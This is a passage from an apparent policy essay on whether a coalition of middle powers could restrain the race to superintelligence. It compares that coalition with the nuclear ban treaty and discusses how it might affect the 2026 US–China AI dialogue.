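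Allied governments would find this easier to accept, because they would get something valuable soon without having to break with Washington. But it would probably speed up the race that the coalition is supposed to stop. Middle powers also could not use the same chips both to reward American cooperation and to penalize American research. Each government would have to decide whether it was more afraid of missing out on superintelligence or of anyone building it.

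### The talks that a treaty could disturb

Critics of the nuclear ban worried that it would undermine the NPT. AI has no equivalent treaty to undermine, which makes an AI treaty less risky but also deprives its supporters of an argument. States without nuclear weapons could say that the five nuclear-weapon states had broken a promise under Article VI, but neither the United States nor China has promised to limit its AI.

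The talks between Washington and Beijing would be the process at risk. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". They planned the next exchange for November. That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work.

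None of these steps limits what companies may build, so an outside coalition would not endanger any existing limits, though it could endanger future ones. If the coalition consisted mostly of American allies, China might suspect that the coalition's penalties would fall on Chinese companies first, and the United States might decide that its allies were helping China catch up. The two countries could also unite against the coalition, as the five nuclear-weapon states did when they rejected the nuclear ban in 2018, and spend their meetings defending their freedom to develop AI.

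Supporters can reply that negotiations among other states need not stop the talks, and that nobody has shown that the nuclear ban caused an NPT conference to fail. The middle-power proposal goes further and predicts that a large enough coalition would push the superpowers towards agreement. Each would have a reason to join first, because doing so could badly weaken the other. That might work if both expected the members to enforce the rules evenly. But if either suspected that its rival would join, gain access to the coalition's chips and continue its research in secret, the same pressure would make it less willing to talk.
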